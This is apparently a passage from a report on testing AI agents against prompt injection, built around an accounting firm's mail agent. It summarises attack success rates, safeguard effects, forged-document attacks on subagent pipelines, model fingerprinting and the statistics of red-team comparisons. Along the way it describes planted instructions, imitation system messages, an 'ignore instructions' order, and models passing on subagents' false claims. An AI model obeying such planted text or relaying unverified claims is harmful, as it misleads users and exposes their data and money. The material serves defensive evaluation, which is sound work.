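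If small and large models resisted manipulation equally well after equal training, the only reason to ban small models from untrusted mail would be that many of them receive so little training. If resistance still rose with size when each model was trained with the same amount of computing, OpenClaw's rule would be well supported. Howe and colleagues' findings make a third result plausible, in which larger models resist better when trained on the same number of examples but not when trained with the same amount of computing. In that case, the firm could keep a small model if its developer was willing to train it longer than the larger ones.

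## How resistance changes with the deployment setting

In the late-2025 competition, people hijacked agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 1.3% of attempts, and that result is much of the case for cheap models. Anthropic measured much higher rates in its own tests of the same model. The browsing figure below comes from Anthropic's page on its browser defences, and the figures for computer use and coding come from its *Transparency Hub* (Anthropic, 2026), which summarises the company's safety tests.

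| Test of Haiku 4.5, without extra safeguards | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Late-2025 competition, several surfaces | 1.3% |
| Browsing | 12.0% |
| Computer use | 19% |
| Coding | 58% |

Part of the spread comes from differences between the attackers. People in the competition were still experimenting, so many of their attempts failed. The computer-use and coding tests used a Gray Swan program that had been refined against earlier Claude models, possibly including Haiku 4.5. But this same program succeeded three times as often in coding as in computer use. If a firm had chosen Haiku 4.5 as a coding agent because of the 1.3% figure, the program could have hijacked that agent more than half the time.

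### The surface

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 also reports results for the older Opus 4.8, which show how much one model's resistance can vary with the deployment setting. The table gives the share of manipulation attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8.

| Setting | Coding | Computer use | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on, no safeguards | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Reasoning off, no safeguards | 17.44% | 6.21% | 17.8% |
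| Reasoning on, safeguards on | 2.09% | 5.11% | 0.08% |
| Reasoning off, safeguards on | 4.11% | 3.75% | 0.08% |

With reasoning on and no safeguards, attackers succeeded more than four times as often in browsing as in coding. Professional testers wrote the browsing attacks, while Gray Swan's program produced the coding attacks, so part of the gap may come from the attacks rather than the setting.

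Haiku 5.5's resistance varies even more. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 0.2% of the time in coding, 4.0% in tool use and 24.4% when the model operated a computer through its screen. The overall figure of 7.1% describes none of these settings well. If the accounting firm's agent opens messages through a mail tool, the closest figure is 4.0%. If the same model clicks through the same mailbox in a browser window, the closest figure is 24.4%.

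Manipulation is probably harder to resist on screens because a screenshot lacks the markers that label a mail tool's output as a tool result, so the model has to judge from appearance alone which text came from a stranger.

Haiku 5.5 did much better in a second test of computer use, in which Gray Swan's program succeeded in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts. On the benchmark, attackers succeeded 24.4% of the time within 15 tries, so at least 1.6% of single attempts must have worked, more than 16 times the program's rate. The benchmark uses attacks that people wrote, while the program had learned from older Claude models, and Haiku 5.5 may be good at resisting the kind of attack that worked on those models. Until the firm has run its own test, it should plan for the benchmark's higher rate.

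How an attack arrives also matters for OpenAI's models. According to TechRepublic, GPT-5.6 rarely failed against injections typed directly into the chat but did worse against those that came through tools and outside content.

### Safeguards

Anthropic's safeguards work at two points. Probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. A separate classifier can block dangerous tool calls that the model makes anyway. Anthropic used both, a combination it calls auto mode, in the browsing test but only the probes in the other two tests.

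The probes cut successful attempts against Opus 4.8 by about 70% in coding with reasoning on, but by 28% in computer use. Attackers broke eight of the 14 computer-use scenarios with probes and seven without, so the probes gave no visible protection against someone who keeps trying. In browsing, auto mode stopped all but one of 1,290 attempts. The second layer may account for most of that result, but Anthropic did not report results for each layer separately.

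Safeguards also helped the low-cost Haiku 4.5. An early set barely reduced the rate at which attackers hijacked it in browsing, from 12.0% to 11.1%, but an improved set cut the rate to 2.4%. Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, had a rate of 8.0% without safeguards and 1.4% with the improved set. In this test, attackers hijacked Haiku 4.5 with the improved safeguards less than a third as often as Opus 4.5 without any.

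A firm that builds its own agent may not get these safeguards. VentureBeat (2026) points out that they come with Anthropic's finished products, such as its browser extension and Cowork, but not with the programming interface (API) that developers use. The accounting firm's mail agent runs through the API, so the figures without safeguards apply unless the firm adds its own.

LlamaFirewall, a free tool from Meta, combines a filter for incoming text with a check on the agent's behaviour. VentureBeat reports that it cut the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%. That result is weak evidence of protection against attackers who adapt, since Ma and colleagues found that rewritten attacks got past a filter that had stopped every ready-made one.

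Even "with safeguards" can mean several things. VentureBeat cites a 0.5% attack success rate for Opus 4.8 in browsing, from the model's original system card. Anthropic later reported 0.08% with auto mode. The difference is only about five successful attempts, but a buyer still needs to know which safeguards each figure describes.

### Reasoning

Turning on reasoning made Opus 4.8 safer in coding but less safe in browsing. Attackers' success rate fell from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding. In browsing, it rose from 17.8% to 31.5%, and the number of scenarios they broke rose from 60 to 81 of 129. Both changes are too large to be due to chance.

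Reasoning has no consistent effect on other models either. In computer use, the attack success rate against Sonnet 5, the cheapest model in Anthropic's comparison, was 2.25% with reasoning on and 6.04% with it off. In coding and browsing, reasoning hardly affected the model's resistance. Opus 5 changed little in any setting.

Reasoning could plausibly raise or lower a model's resistance to manipulation. It lets the model check a planted instruction against the user's request, but it also lets the model generate reasons to follow the instruction, much as the models in Yang and colleagues' study continued from bad lines of thought.

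The amount of reasoning a low-cost model does is easy to change by accident. Anthropic's developer page lists the default effort as "medium" for Haiku 5.5 and "high" for Sonnet 5.5, so a firm that replaces Sonnet with Haiku and keeps the defaults also lowers the effort setting. Within that setting, Haiku varies how long it reasons about each request, so it might reason very little about an email that looks routine.

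Developers also can't change Haiku 5.5's sampling settings, which control how randomly it chooses each token. Any value other than the default produces an error. This rules out setting the randomness to zero, a common way to make a model's output more repeatable, and the agent might file a message correctly on one run and obey the same message on the next.

### The system prompt

Developers often test a model with their own system prompt or none, while most operators write one for their own task. A system prompt can change the results a lot when it addresses the behaviour being tested. For example, the prompt on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, includes an instruction to treat political views even-handedly. With this prompt, Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged opposing views in 60.2% of answers, compared with 41.4% through the API without it.

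The same service's prompt did not make the Haiku models better at resisting users who tried, over several messages, to get help with election abuses. Haiku 5.5 responded appropriately throughout 99% of these conversations without the prompt and 98% with it. For Haiku 4.5, the figures were 93% and 87%, so the prompt may have made that model easier to manipulate.

Pogorelec reports that Haiku 5.5 did worse than its predecessor in weapons conversations when Anthropic ran the model through the API without a system prompt. In a broader test with a near-final version of the claude.ai system prompt, Haiku 5.5 gave harmless answers to 99.71% of harmful requests. A company that uses the API can't assume that figure applies to its own product.

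These tests measure refusal, but a mail agent's prompt serves a different purpose. A written rule against sending client documents outside the firm would close the gap that an instruction hierarchy otherwise leaves. The rule adds only a few tokens to each message, but the firm should retest the agent after adding it, because a new rule can make the agent refuse legitimate work.

### Compressed and retrained copies

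People who run a downloadable model often use a copy compressed by quantization. Developers usually publish parameters as 16-bit numbers, and quantization rounds them to fewer bits, often four, which allow only 16 levels. At four bits, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 4 gigabytes of memory instead of 16.

The rounding slightly changes the probability of every possible token. When one choice is much more likely than the others, as it usually is in routine filing, the result stays the same. But the choice between filing a stranger's email and obeying it may be close. If compression raised the chance of obeying from 2% to 4%, a test on ordinary mail would not detect the change, yet a mass mailing would hijack twice as many agents. Compression could just as well lower the rate. An operator therefore can't judge how well the compressed copy resists from the original model's score or from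 a check that the copy still does its ordinary work.

Fine-tuning can change resistance much more, because its purpose is to change what the model does. Retraining by He and colleagues, for example, made four downloadable models ignore nearly all ready-made attacks. Fine-tuning for another purpose could also undo some of the resistance a developer trained into the model. Nvidia's researchers suggest using logged examples to teach a small model its job. If a firm's logs come from ordinary days, nearly all the examples will show a model doing what its input asked, and almost none will show it ignoring a planted instruction. The firm could add messages that contain planted instructions, paired with correct responses, to its training data, along with harmless messages that look suspicious.

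Distillation trains a small model to reproduce a larger model's outputs on a set of examples. Resistance to manipulation carries over reliably only if those examples include attacks that the larger model resisted. A seller's claim that a small model was distilled from a famous large one is therefore no evidence that the small model is hard to hijack.

### A cheap subagent under a strong model

Companies can also combine a strong model that plans the work with cheap models that do the reading. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested whether the strong model makes up for the cheap models' weakness, using 58,589 trials.

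The researchers used two widely sold coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In Claude Code, Opus 5 gave work to Haiku 4.5. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol gave work to the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra. Each system answered questions about 180 fictional facts, such as who had designed a treaty, by searching a folder that contained the genuine record and at least one forged document contradicting it. A careful reader could spot most of the forgeries, because they were dated earlier than the record they supposedly corrected and lacked its catalogue line.

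The table shows how many of the 180 questions each arrangement got wrong because of the forgery.

| Product and forgery | Strong model reads alone | Cheaper model reads alone | Strong model relies on cheaper one | Strong model relies on an equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, a senior archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, a senior archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

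Delegating the reading to a model as strong as the planner did no harm, so the cheaper model's weakness caused most of the errors. The paper's title slightly overstates the result, because with five forged documents, Opus 5 and Haiku together made far fewer errors than Haiku alone. The pair also often failed on different facts than Haiku did alone.

A strong reader doesn't protect against every forgery. When the models read the files without subagents, a simple notice claiming to correct the record fooled Opus 5 on 31 questions and Sol on 172. When the researchers removed the telltale signs from the notice, both models got nearly every question wrong, whether they or their subagents did the reading. A strong reader therefore helps mainly when the document contains a clue that a weaker reader would miss. For the subagent tests, the researchers forced the strong models to delegate by removing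 Opus's file tools and instructing Sol to use subagents. In ordinary use, the strong models might open some of the files themselves.

Part of the problem is that the cheap model's summary often leaves out the clues. Opus 5 noticed the missing catalogue information every time it read the five forged documents itself, but Haiku's report mentioned that it was missing in only 96 of 180 cases. Opus then gave the forged answer in 21 of those 96 cases and in 54 of the 84 where the report had no warning. Such warnings did not clearly reduce errors in the test with the archivist's note, so lost clues can't be the whole explanation.

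Strong models also seem more likely to accept a report from their own subagent than from another agent of equal standing. When the researchers gave models the same false report from each source, the models accepted it 85% of the time as a subagent's result and 46% of the time as a message from an equal. In this comparison, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 always rejected the report from the equal but accepted it from the subagent.

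Testing a model only by arguing with it can give a misleading picture of its resistance. In simulated conversations with 18 models, those that best resisted another agent's unsupported claim tended to be the most easily misled by a forged document. Sonnet 5 never gave in to the claim but always accepted the document. Haiku 4.5 gave in to the claim 28% of the time and accepted the document 26% of the time, while the small Llama-3.1-8B gave in to the claim 51% of the time and accepted the document 8% of the time.

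Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review the alignment section of Opus 5's system card. The review cited internal reports and early measurements suggesting that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

In simulations, Wang and Mannby had five strong models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, write up the conclusions of a worker that an attacker had misled. The models repeated the worker's mistake in 751 of 757 cases. When they were given the original document, they made no errors in 780 trials, although the worker was still wrong. In a real coding agent, a verifier that made the subagent quote the original record cut errors from 15 in 40 to 3 in 40, and a verifier that was only told the folder might be unreliable cut them to 1 in 40. The difference between the two verifiers could easily be due to chance, so a simple warning may work as well as quotation in practice.

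For the accounting firm, the danger is an email that falsely reports a supplier's new bank details. Haiku summarises the claim as fact, and the planning model updates the payment record, though neither model has obeyed a planted command. In Wang and Mannby's tests, explicit instructions to the reader model failed everywhere, and the attacks that worked looked like ordinary records.

The firm could let Haiku read every email and have ordinary software attach the original for Opus 5.5 to read whenever Haiku's report would lead to a payment or a change in the records. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens, so using it to read ten thousand emails of 500 tokens each would cost $20. If one email in a hundred needs this second reading, it would add 20 cents to the 50 cents spent on Haiku.

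This arrangement partly undoes CaMeL's protection, which comes from keeping strangers' text away from the planner. A second strong model with no tools could make the comparison instead and tell the planner only whether the report matches the email. That model still couldn't detect a convincing lie in the email itself, so a change of bank details should also require a phone call to the supplier.

### What a behaviour profile should record

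Published figures are hard to compare because developers measure different things and have no common standard. VentureBeat compared four companies' disclosures in the spring of 2026. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.963 for resisting known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services. Anthropic reported the 31.5% attack success rate against Opus 4.8 in browsing. OpenAI's score can be converted to a 3.7% failure rate, but the two tests still involved different surfaces and attackers. Google published no rate, and Meta tested its filters rather than a model.

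A firm can still make its own profiles comparable by recording the same fields each time.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and hosting platform; for a downloaded model, its numerical precision and any further training |
| Instructions and tools | Full system prompt, tool descriptions, and what each tool may do |
| Reasoning and sampling | Effort level, whether the model can skip reasoning, and any sampling settings |
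| Safeguards | Each filter, tool-call check and approval step, with results for the model alone and for the complete system |
| Role | Whether the model reads sources itself or relies on a subagent, which model the subagent uses, and whether originals travel with its reports |
| Surface | How outside content reaches the model, such as through a mail tool, a web page's text or a screenshot |
| Manipulation | Planted instructions, false records, forged messages or persuasion, reported separately |
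| Attacker | Ready-made attacks, people or an adaptive program; what the attacker knows and how many tries it gets |
| Attack results | Success per attempt and per scenario, with the number of each and a definition of success |
| Ordinary results | Tasks completed with and without attacks, and harmless requests refused |

To find out whether it can lower Haiku's effort setting to save money, the firm should test both settings on the same surface against an attacker with the same budget, and change nothing else. If it also rewrites the system prompt between tests, it won't know which change caused any difference in resistance.

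## How resistance changes between model versions

Suppose the accounting firm had measured its mail agent's behaviour profile on Claude Haiku 4.5. When Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 in October 2026 at a tenth of the price, the firm would have had good reason to switch, but its measurements would have described only the old model.

### Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5

Pogorelec reports how the two versions did in Anthropic's tests of misuse:

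| Measure | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious coding requests refused | 66.6% | 84.3% |
| Malicious computer-use requests refused | 58.9% | 82.6% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 3.05% | 0.82% |

The coding requests were for things like malware and spyware, and the computer-use requests were for surveillance and unauthorised data collection. Haiku 5.5 complied with less than half as many of these requests as Haiku 4.5.

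Haiku 5.5 wrongly refused fewer harmless questions on sensitive topics and helped with more of the permitted security work in the coding test, so it was not simply refusing more of everything. By contrast, Anthropic found a few months earlier that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 in long conversations in which a simulated user gradually steered the model towards a harmful outcome. It did better than the previous version on influence operations and on tracking and surveillance, but worse on weapons when it had no system prompt. A company that runs the model without a system prompt would therefore have lost some protection by upgrading.

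Resistance to hijacking seems to have risen a lot. In computer-use tests, Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded in 19% of attempts against Haiku 4.5 and in fewer than 0.1% against Haiku 5.5. But Anthropic ran those tests about a year apart, and the attacker and its scenarios may have changed, so the two figures don't measure the improvement exactly.

The switch also changes the configuration in ways the firm didn't choose. The firm can't run Haiku 5.5 with reasoning off, so if it ran the old model that way, it can't repeat its old test. The new model splits text into more tokens, about 30% more by Anthropic's estimate and 25% more on a long prompt that Willison measured. A prompt of 85,000 tokens on Haiku 4.5 would therefore exceed 100,000 tokens on Haiku 5.5, which costs more above that length. If the firm's software trims long email threads to a fixed number of tokens, the new model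 will receive less of each one.

### Pasted text and Opus 5.5

A single release can improve a model's resistance to prompt injection in some ways and weaken it in others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the new model as "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". The injection tests in Anthropic's system card support this, but the card also describes an exception.

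The exception is that Opus 5.5 is more likely than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own prompts, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), a blog post that quotes the card. Digital Matters found no figure for the size of the change.

An employee might paste a supplier's email into a chat window and ask for a summary, without noticing that the email contains an instruction for the model to do something else. The pasted text is part of the user's message and lacks the markers that label a tool result, so the model can only use the wording to tell where the request ends and the email begins.

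Software can create the same problem without anyone pasting text. A simple mail-sorting program might put each email directly in the user's message and ask the model for a category. An accounting firm whose agent opens mail through a tool would probably have become more resistant to manipulation by moving to Opus 5.5, while a firm with this simpler program might have become less resistant. Haiku 5.5 belongs to the same model family as Opus 5.5, so a firm that uses it this way should test it for the same weakness.

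Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists following instructions in pasted text as a problem developers may notice, and advises them to mark pasted text in user messages. These marks are only more tokens in the model's input, so the firm should test whether they work.

Opus 5.5's results on misuse were also mixed. As a coding and computer-use agent, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared, but it helped with legitimate security work at the highest rate. In long conversations, its handling of biological weapons topics improved, but its handling of surveillance and influence operations got worse.

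Developers can also misread a comparison between versions because a setting can keep its name while its effect changes. Anthropic warns that a given effort level doesn't produce the same amount of reasoning in different models, and that Opus 5.5 tends to reason more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level. A firm that tests both at "high" therefore changes both the model and the amount of reasoning. That is fine if the firm wants to know what will happen when it switches models without changing the setting, but it won't learn which change caused a difference.

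### Changes without notice

In these cases Anthropic announced a new model under a new name. A model can also change while its name stays the same.

A firm's software requests a model by name. If the name identifies a dated snapshot, it always refers to the same set of parameters. An alias refers to whichever snapshot the provider currently chooses, so the provider can switch every customer using it to a new snapshot without causing errors in their software. A model directory's page, *Claude Haiku 4.5*, lists both a name ending in 20251001 and one with no date. 0din's *Claude 3.5 Haiku*, a page on a security scoreboard, describes its undated entry as "currently pointing to" the release of 22 October 2024, so anyone who relied on that score would need to check which release the name refers to now.

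A model's name doesn't always show whether the version is fixed. Anthropic's developer page lists Haiku 5.5 only under an undated name, which could still refer to a fixed version. Buyers can check the company's naming rules, which are on a separate page. Even a snapshot fixes only the model's parameters, so the provider may still change the filters or the software that runs the model.

Snapshots also expire, so a firm can only postpone a change of version. Anthropic promised to keep Haiku 4.5 available until at least 15 October 2026, a date that has passed, and Haiku 5.5 until at least 7 October 2027.

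A buyer who goes through a reseller has even less control. The reseller might serve a cheaper model under an expensive one's name, or a compressed copy of the right model, which may resist manipulation better or worse than the original. It might also add instructions that the buyer never sees. A hacked router between the buyer and the provider could do the same without the reseller's knowledge.

### Recognising a model by how it works

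Asking a model for its name is a poor check, because a reseller can instruct it to give any answer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, instead identify the model inside a coding agent by how it goes about its work. (A harness is the software that runs an agent's tools and passes their results to the model.) Their method, LIDAR, works like this:

1. The buyer runs the harness on its own computer and connects it to a source it trusts, such as the developer's own service.
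2. The agent does three small coding jobs, each in two versions and each in a fresh session. In one job it fixes a bug, and only the second version tells it to run the tests afterwards. In another, the second version makes the first test run fail with a temporary error. In the last, the second version includes an outdated test that contradicts the user's instructions.
3. LIDAR turns the records of the six runs into a fingerprint of 272 numbers. Some describe a single run, such as whether the agent inspected the cause of the error before trying again. Others are averages and standard deviations over all six.
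4. The buyer repeats this 15 times to build a reference for the model, and does the same for other models the reseller might substitute.
5. Later, the buyer runs the same jobs through the reseller and compares the new fingerprint with every reference.

For a new fingerprint *x*, each candidate model *c* gets the score

*s*(*c*) = log [ (1/*n*) Σᵢ exp(−*d*ᵢ² / 2*t*) ]

Here *n* is the number of reference fingerprints for that model, and *d*ᵢ is the distance from *x* to the *i*-th of them, after LIDAR has moved it part of the way towards the model's average. The distance gives less weight to features that vary a lot between runs of the same model. The constant *t* controls how quickly the score falls as distance increases. LIDAR picks the model with the highest score, and a second step checks whether the match is good enough to accept.

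The researchers tested 24 models from eight families in three harnesses. Guessing would have been right 4% of the time.

| Harness | Right model picked out of 24 | Best rival method | Known models recognised when others are possible | Unknown models wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 91.4% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 15.0% |
| OpenHands | 98.9% | 81.3% | 70.8% | 11.7% |
| mini-swe-agent | 96.3% | 66.7% | 73.0% | 12.3% |

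The last two columns come from a harder test, in which LIDAR had references for 16 models but the service might be running one of four others. Buyers are usually in this position, because they can't collect references for every model a reseller might use.

In that test, LIDAR failed to confirm between 24% and 29% of the fingerprints from known models. If one service in a hundred were dishonest, a buyer who checked a hundred services once each would get about 25 false alarms and at most one real alarm. A single failed check is therefore a reason to run the jobs again. The researchers treat only a sustained deviation as evidence that the model has changed.

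A dishonest seller could evade the method by recognising the published jobs and sending only those to the genuine model, or by training a cheap model to imitate an expensive one's habits. The researchers tested neither. They did test instructions that hide the model's identity, which lowered accuracy from 97.2% to 91.7% in one harness and not at all in another, on a smaller set of six models. They also assume a single model does all the work, so the method may fail on a service that sends different steps to different models.

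LIDAR is more useful to the accounting firm as a pattern for its own tests than as a finished tool. The researchers tested only coding agents, and their 24 models included neither Haiku 5.5 nor GPT-6 Luna. The firm could write similar jobs for its mailbox, such as a filing task in which the first call to the mail server fails. These jobs might not reveal a compressed copy of a model, and the study did not test any compressed copies.

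### Predicting weakness from similar models

A buyer who suspects that a model has changed needs to know whether it has become easier to manipulate. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) try to predict this from a few of the model's answers in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. They assume that a model that answers like previously tested models will also fail like them.

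The researchers had stored responses from 82 models to 2,622 prompts, most of them jailbreak attempts. To assess a new model, they send it a small random sample of these prompts. Another program converts each answer into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to answers with similar meanings. For *m* prompts, the distance between two models is the square root of the summed squared differences between their lists, divided by √*m*. The researchers use these distances to place all the models on an eight-dimensional map, then estimate the new model's attack success rate from its position.

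The map alone is not their best predictor. They combine it with the share of jailbreaks that worked in the small sample:

estimate = *α* × rate in the sample + (1 − *α*) × prediction from the map

The weight on direct evidence, *α*, averaged 17% with one prompt and 84% with 50, so the map matters most when there is almost no direct evidence. With 50 prompts, 98% fewer than a full evaluation, combining the map with direct evidence identified the most susceptible quarter of models with a score of 0.94, and the map alone got 0.87. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a method catches more of the susceptible models and flags fewer others. A perfect method gets 1, and random guessing would get about 0.25. Counting successful jailbreaks across the 50 prompts did about as well as the combination, so a buyer who can run that many prompts gains little from the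 map.

With five prompts, even the best method's estimate was off by 10.8 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to identify a very weak model, but not to distinguish a 5% success rate from a 2% one.

Harmless prompts placed the models on the map nearly as well as harmful ones. A firm could therefore save its agent's answers to a fixed set of ordinary questions, ask them again every week, and run its attack tests when the answers shift a lot. But this check can only serve as a warning. Helm and colleagues predicted single-message jailbreaks, not planted instructions, and their models were mostly older ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Training against injections might also change how a model treats a stranger's email without much changing its answers to ordinary questions.

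### Comparing two versions

In the end the firm has to attack both versions and compare the results. Small differences between low rates take many attempts to detect. If a firm tests two versions with separate sets of attacks, the number it needs for each version is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell a rate of 5% from one of 2%, the firm needs about 590 attempts on each version. A much bigger change, like the rise in Haiku's refusals of malicious coding requests, would take only about 90.

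The firm can do better by using the same attacks on both versions. Some attacks are stronger than others, and a shared set stops one version from facing a harder test by luck. Suppose the firm makes 500 attacks, which hijack the old version 25 times and the new one 10 times:

| | New version hijacked | New version resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Old version hijacked | 6 | 19 |
| Old version resisted | 4 | 471 |

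McNemar's test, which compares paired results, uses only the 23 attacks that succeeded against one version but not the other. The remaining 477 had the same result on both, so they don't help show which version is more resistant. If the versions were equally resistant, each of the 23 attacks would be equally likely to have succeeded against either one. A split at least as uneven as 19 to 4 would then occur about 0.3% of the time, so the new version very probably resists these attacks better.

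The more the two versions' weaknesses overlap, the fewer attacks a paired test needs. If every attack that works on the new version also works on the old one, about 260 attacks are enough to tell a 5% attack success rate from a 2% one. If the two versions fail independently, the firm again needs about 590.

The choice of attacks can still bias the comparison. Attacks chosen because they worked on the old version favour the new one, so the firm should take its shared attacks from another source or include equal numbers developed against each version. It should also give an adaptive attacker the same budget against both.

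Variants of one attack provide less information than the same number of different attacks. If the firm writes 20 variants for each scenario and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1, it needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many attempts, or about 1,700 instead of 590.

The Opus 5.5 results show why the firm should separately test each route by which text reaches its model, and also count completed tasks and needless refusals. But more comparisons bring more false alarms. With ten independent measures and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, there is a 40% chance that at least one will seem to change when nothing has. The firm can decide in advance which measures would stop an upgrade if they got worse, and repeat the test with new attacks whenever one of them does.

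If each test uses 20,000 input tokens, running 590 tests costs about $1.20 on Haiku 5.5 and $12 on Haiku 4.5, excluding output tokens. The firm will spend far more on writing several hundred attacks that really differ from one another.

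## What a test before deployment can and cannot show

Suppose the accounting firm has written 300 different attacks, run each of them once against its Haiku 5.5 agent, and seen every one fail. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

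(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If all 300 attacks fail, the firm can rule out a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence. It would need 3,000 failed attacks to rule out a rate above 0.1%. With only 40, the rate could still be as high as 7.5%. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a study of layered defences, gives an upper limit of 8.8% for no successes in 40 runs because it uses a two-sided interval, which is slightly more cautious.

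### Six thousand failed emails

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge in which anyone could email Fiu, an OpenClaw assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it leak a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails in several languages, posing as administrators, auditors and emergency responders, but none of them got the secrets.

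The upper bound on the attack success rate is 3/6,000, or 0.05%. A firm that receives 20 hostile emails every working day gets about 5,000 a year, and at that rate two or three of them would succeed.

The attempts weren't independent either. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes, and if the first failed, the other 19 would probably fail too. Counting the 2,000 people instead of their emails raises the upper bound to 0.15%.

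A bigger limitation is that the bound covers only attacks like the ones people tried. Irarrázaval had told Fiu not to reply to emails, to save money, so most attackers learned nothing from a failure. The system prompt also included an instruction not to reveal the file they wanted. In Gray Swan's late-2025 competition, where attackers knew more about their target, 0.5% of attempts succeeded even against Opus 4.5. At that rate, 6,000 emails would have produced about 30 leaks. Opus 4.6 may resist attacks better than Opus 4.5, but the people attacking Fiu also had a harder job, and the result doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

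Irarrázaval became less worried about prompt injection, but suspects that a smaller or less capable model would have done worse. The challenge did not test this, since Fiu ran on one large model. Willison was also impressed, but still advises against deploying any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because even though 6,000 emails failed, someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed.

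### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

When some attacks succeed in testing, the firm knows the success rate per attempt and wants to know how often a persistent attacker would succeed. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.1% of single attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made 15 attempts would succeed at least once 38% of the time (1 − 0.969^15). Anthropic measured 20.0% in its tests.

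Differences in difficulty between scenarios can explain the gap. Suppose attacks have a 14% chance of success in 22% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average is still 3.1% per attempt. After 15 attempts, the attacker has broken about 90% of the weak scenarios, or about 20% of the total. Most of the extra attempts target scenarios that the attacker has already broken or can never break. With repeated attempts, any mixture of easy and hard scenarios leaves a smaller share broken than equally difficult scenarios with the same average.

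Opus 4.5 shows the same effect in figures reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | Single attempts that succeeded | Number of attempts | At least one success, if all attempts were alike | At least one success, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

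With only two kinds of scenario, as in the invented example, the rate would level off at 22% however long the attacker continued. The rate for Opus 4.5 kept rising between the tenth attempt and the hundredth, so its scenarios must have covered a wide range of difficulty. Some tests do reach a ceiling. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), the attack failed in five scenarios regardless of its wording or placement, so even the best strategy the researchers considered could succeed in at most 75% of scenarios.

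The firm therefore learns little about its own task from an average, because that task might be one of the easier ones to attack. In the invented example, a firm with a weak task would face a 14% chance of a successful attack per attempt, even though the published average is 3.1%. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of automated attacks, reports the share of scenarios broken at each number of attempts, which at least shows how fast the risk grows as attempts are repeated.

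### Five runs or a hundred

The same attack can also succeed on one run and fail on the next. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested this with a simulated robot that reads the label on an object and passes the text to a language model, which picks one of two zones for the robot to drive to. Each label combined the legitimate instruction with one of three planted ones. Dorzhiev ran each attack 100 times on each of five models.

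| Model | Parameters | Plain order to ignore instructions | Imitation system message | Imitation chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | about 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With only five runs per attack, every model looked either wholly safe or wholly broken. DeepSeek seemed to obey the imitation chat markers every time, but over 100 runs it obeyed them 61% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 71%. A model with a true rate of 61% would fail five runs out of five about 8% of the time. Dorzhiev had set the randomness of the models' output to zero, but the output of models running on a provider's servers can still vary from run to run.

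The 61% success rate is also flawed, because Dorzhiev counted 15 of the 100 runs as failed attacks when the server had taken too long to answer. The attack succeeded in 72% of the 85 runs that finished, which is a better estimate of how the model responds. A firm that counts every crash or timeout as resistance will make an unreliable agent look safer than it is.

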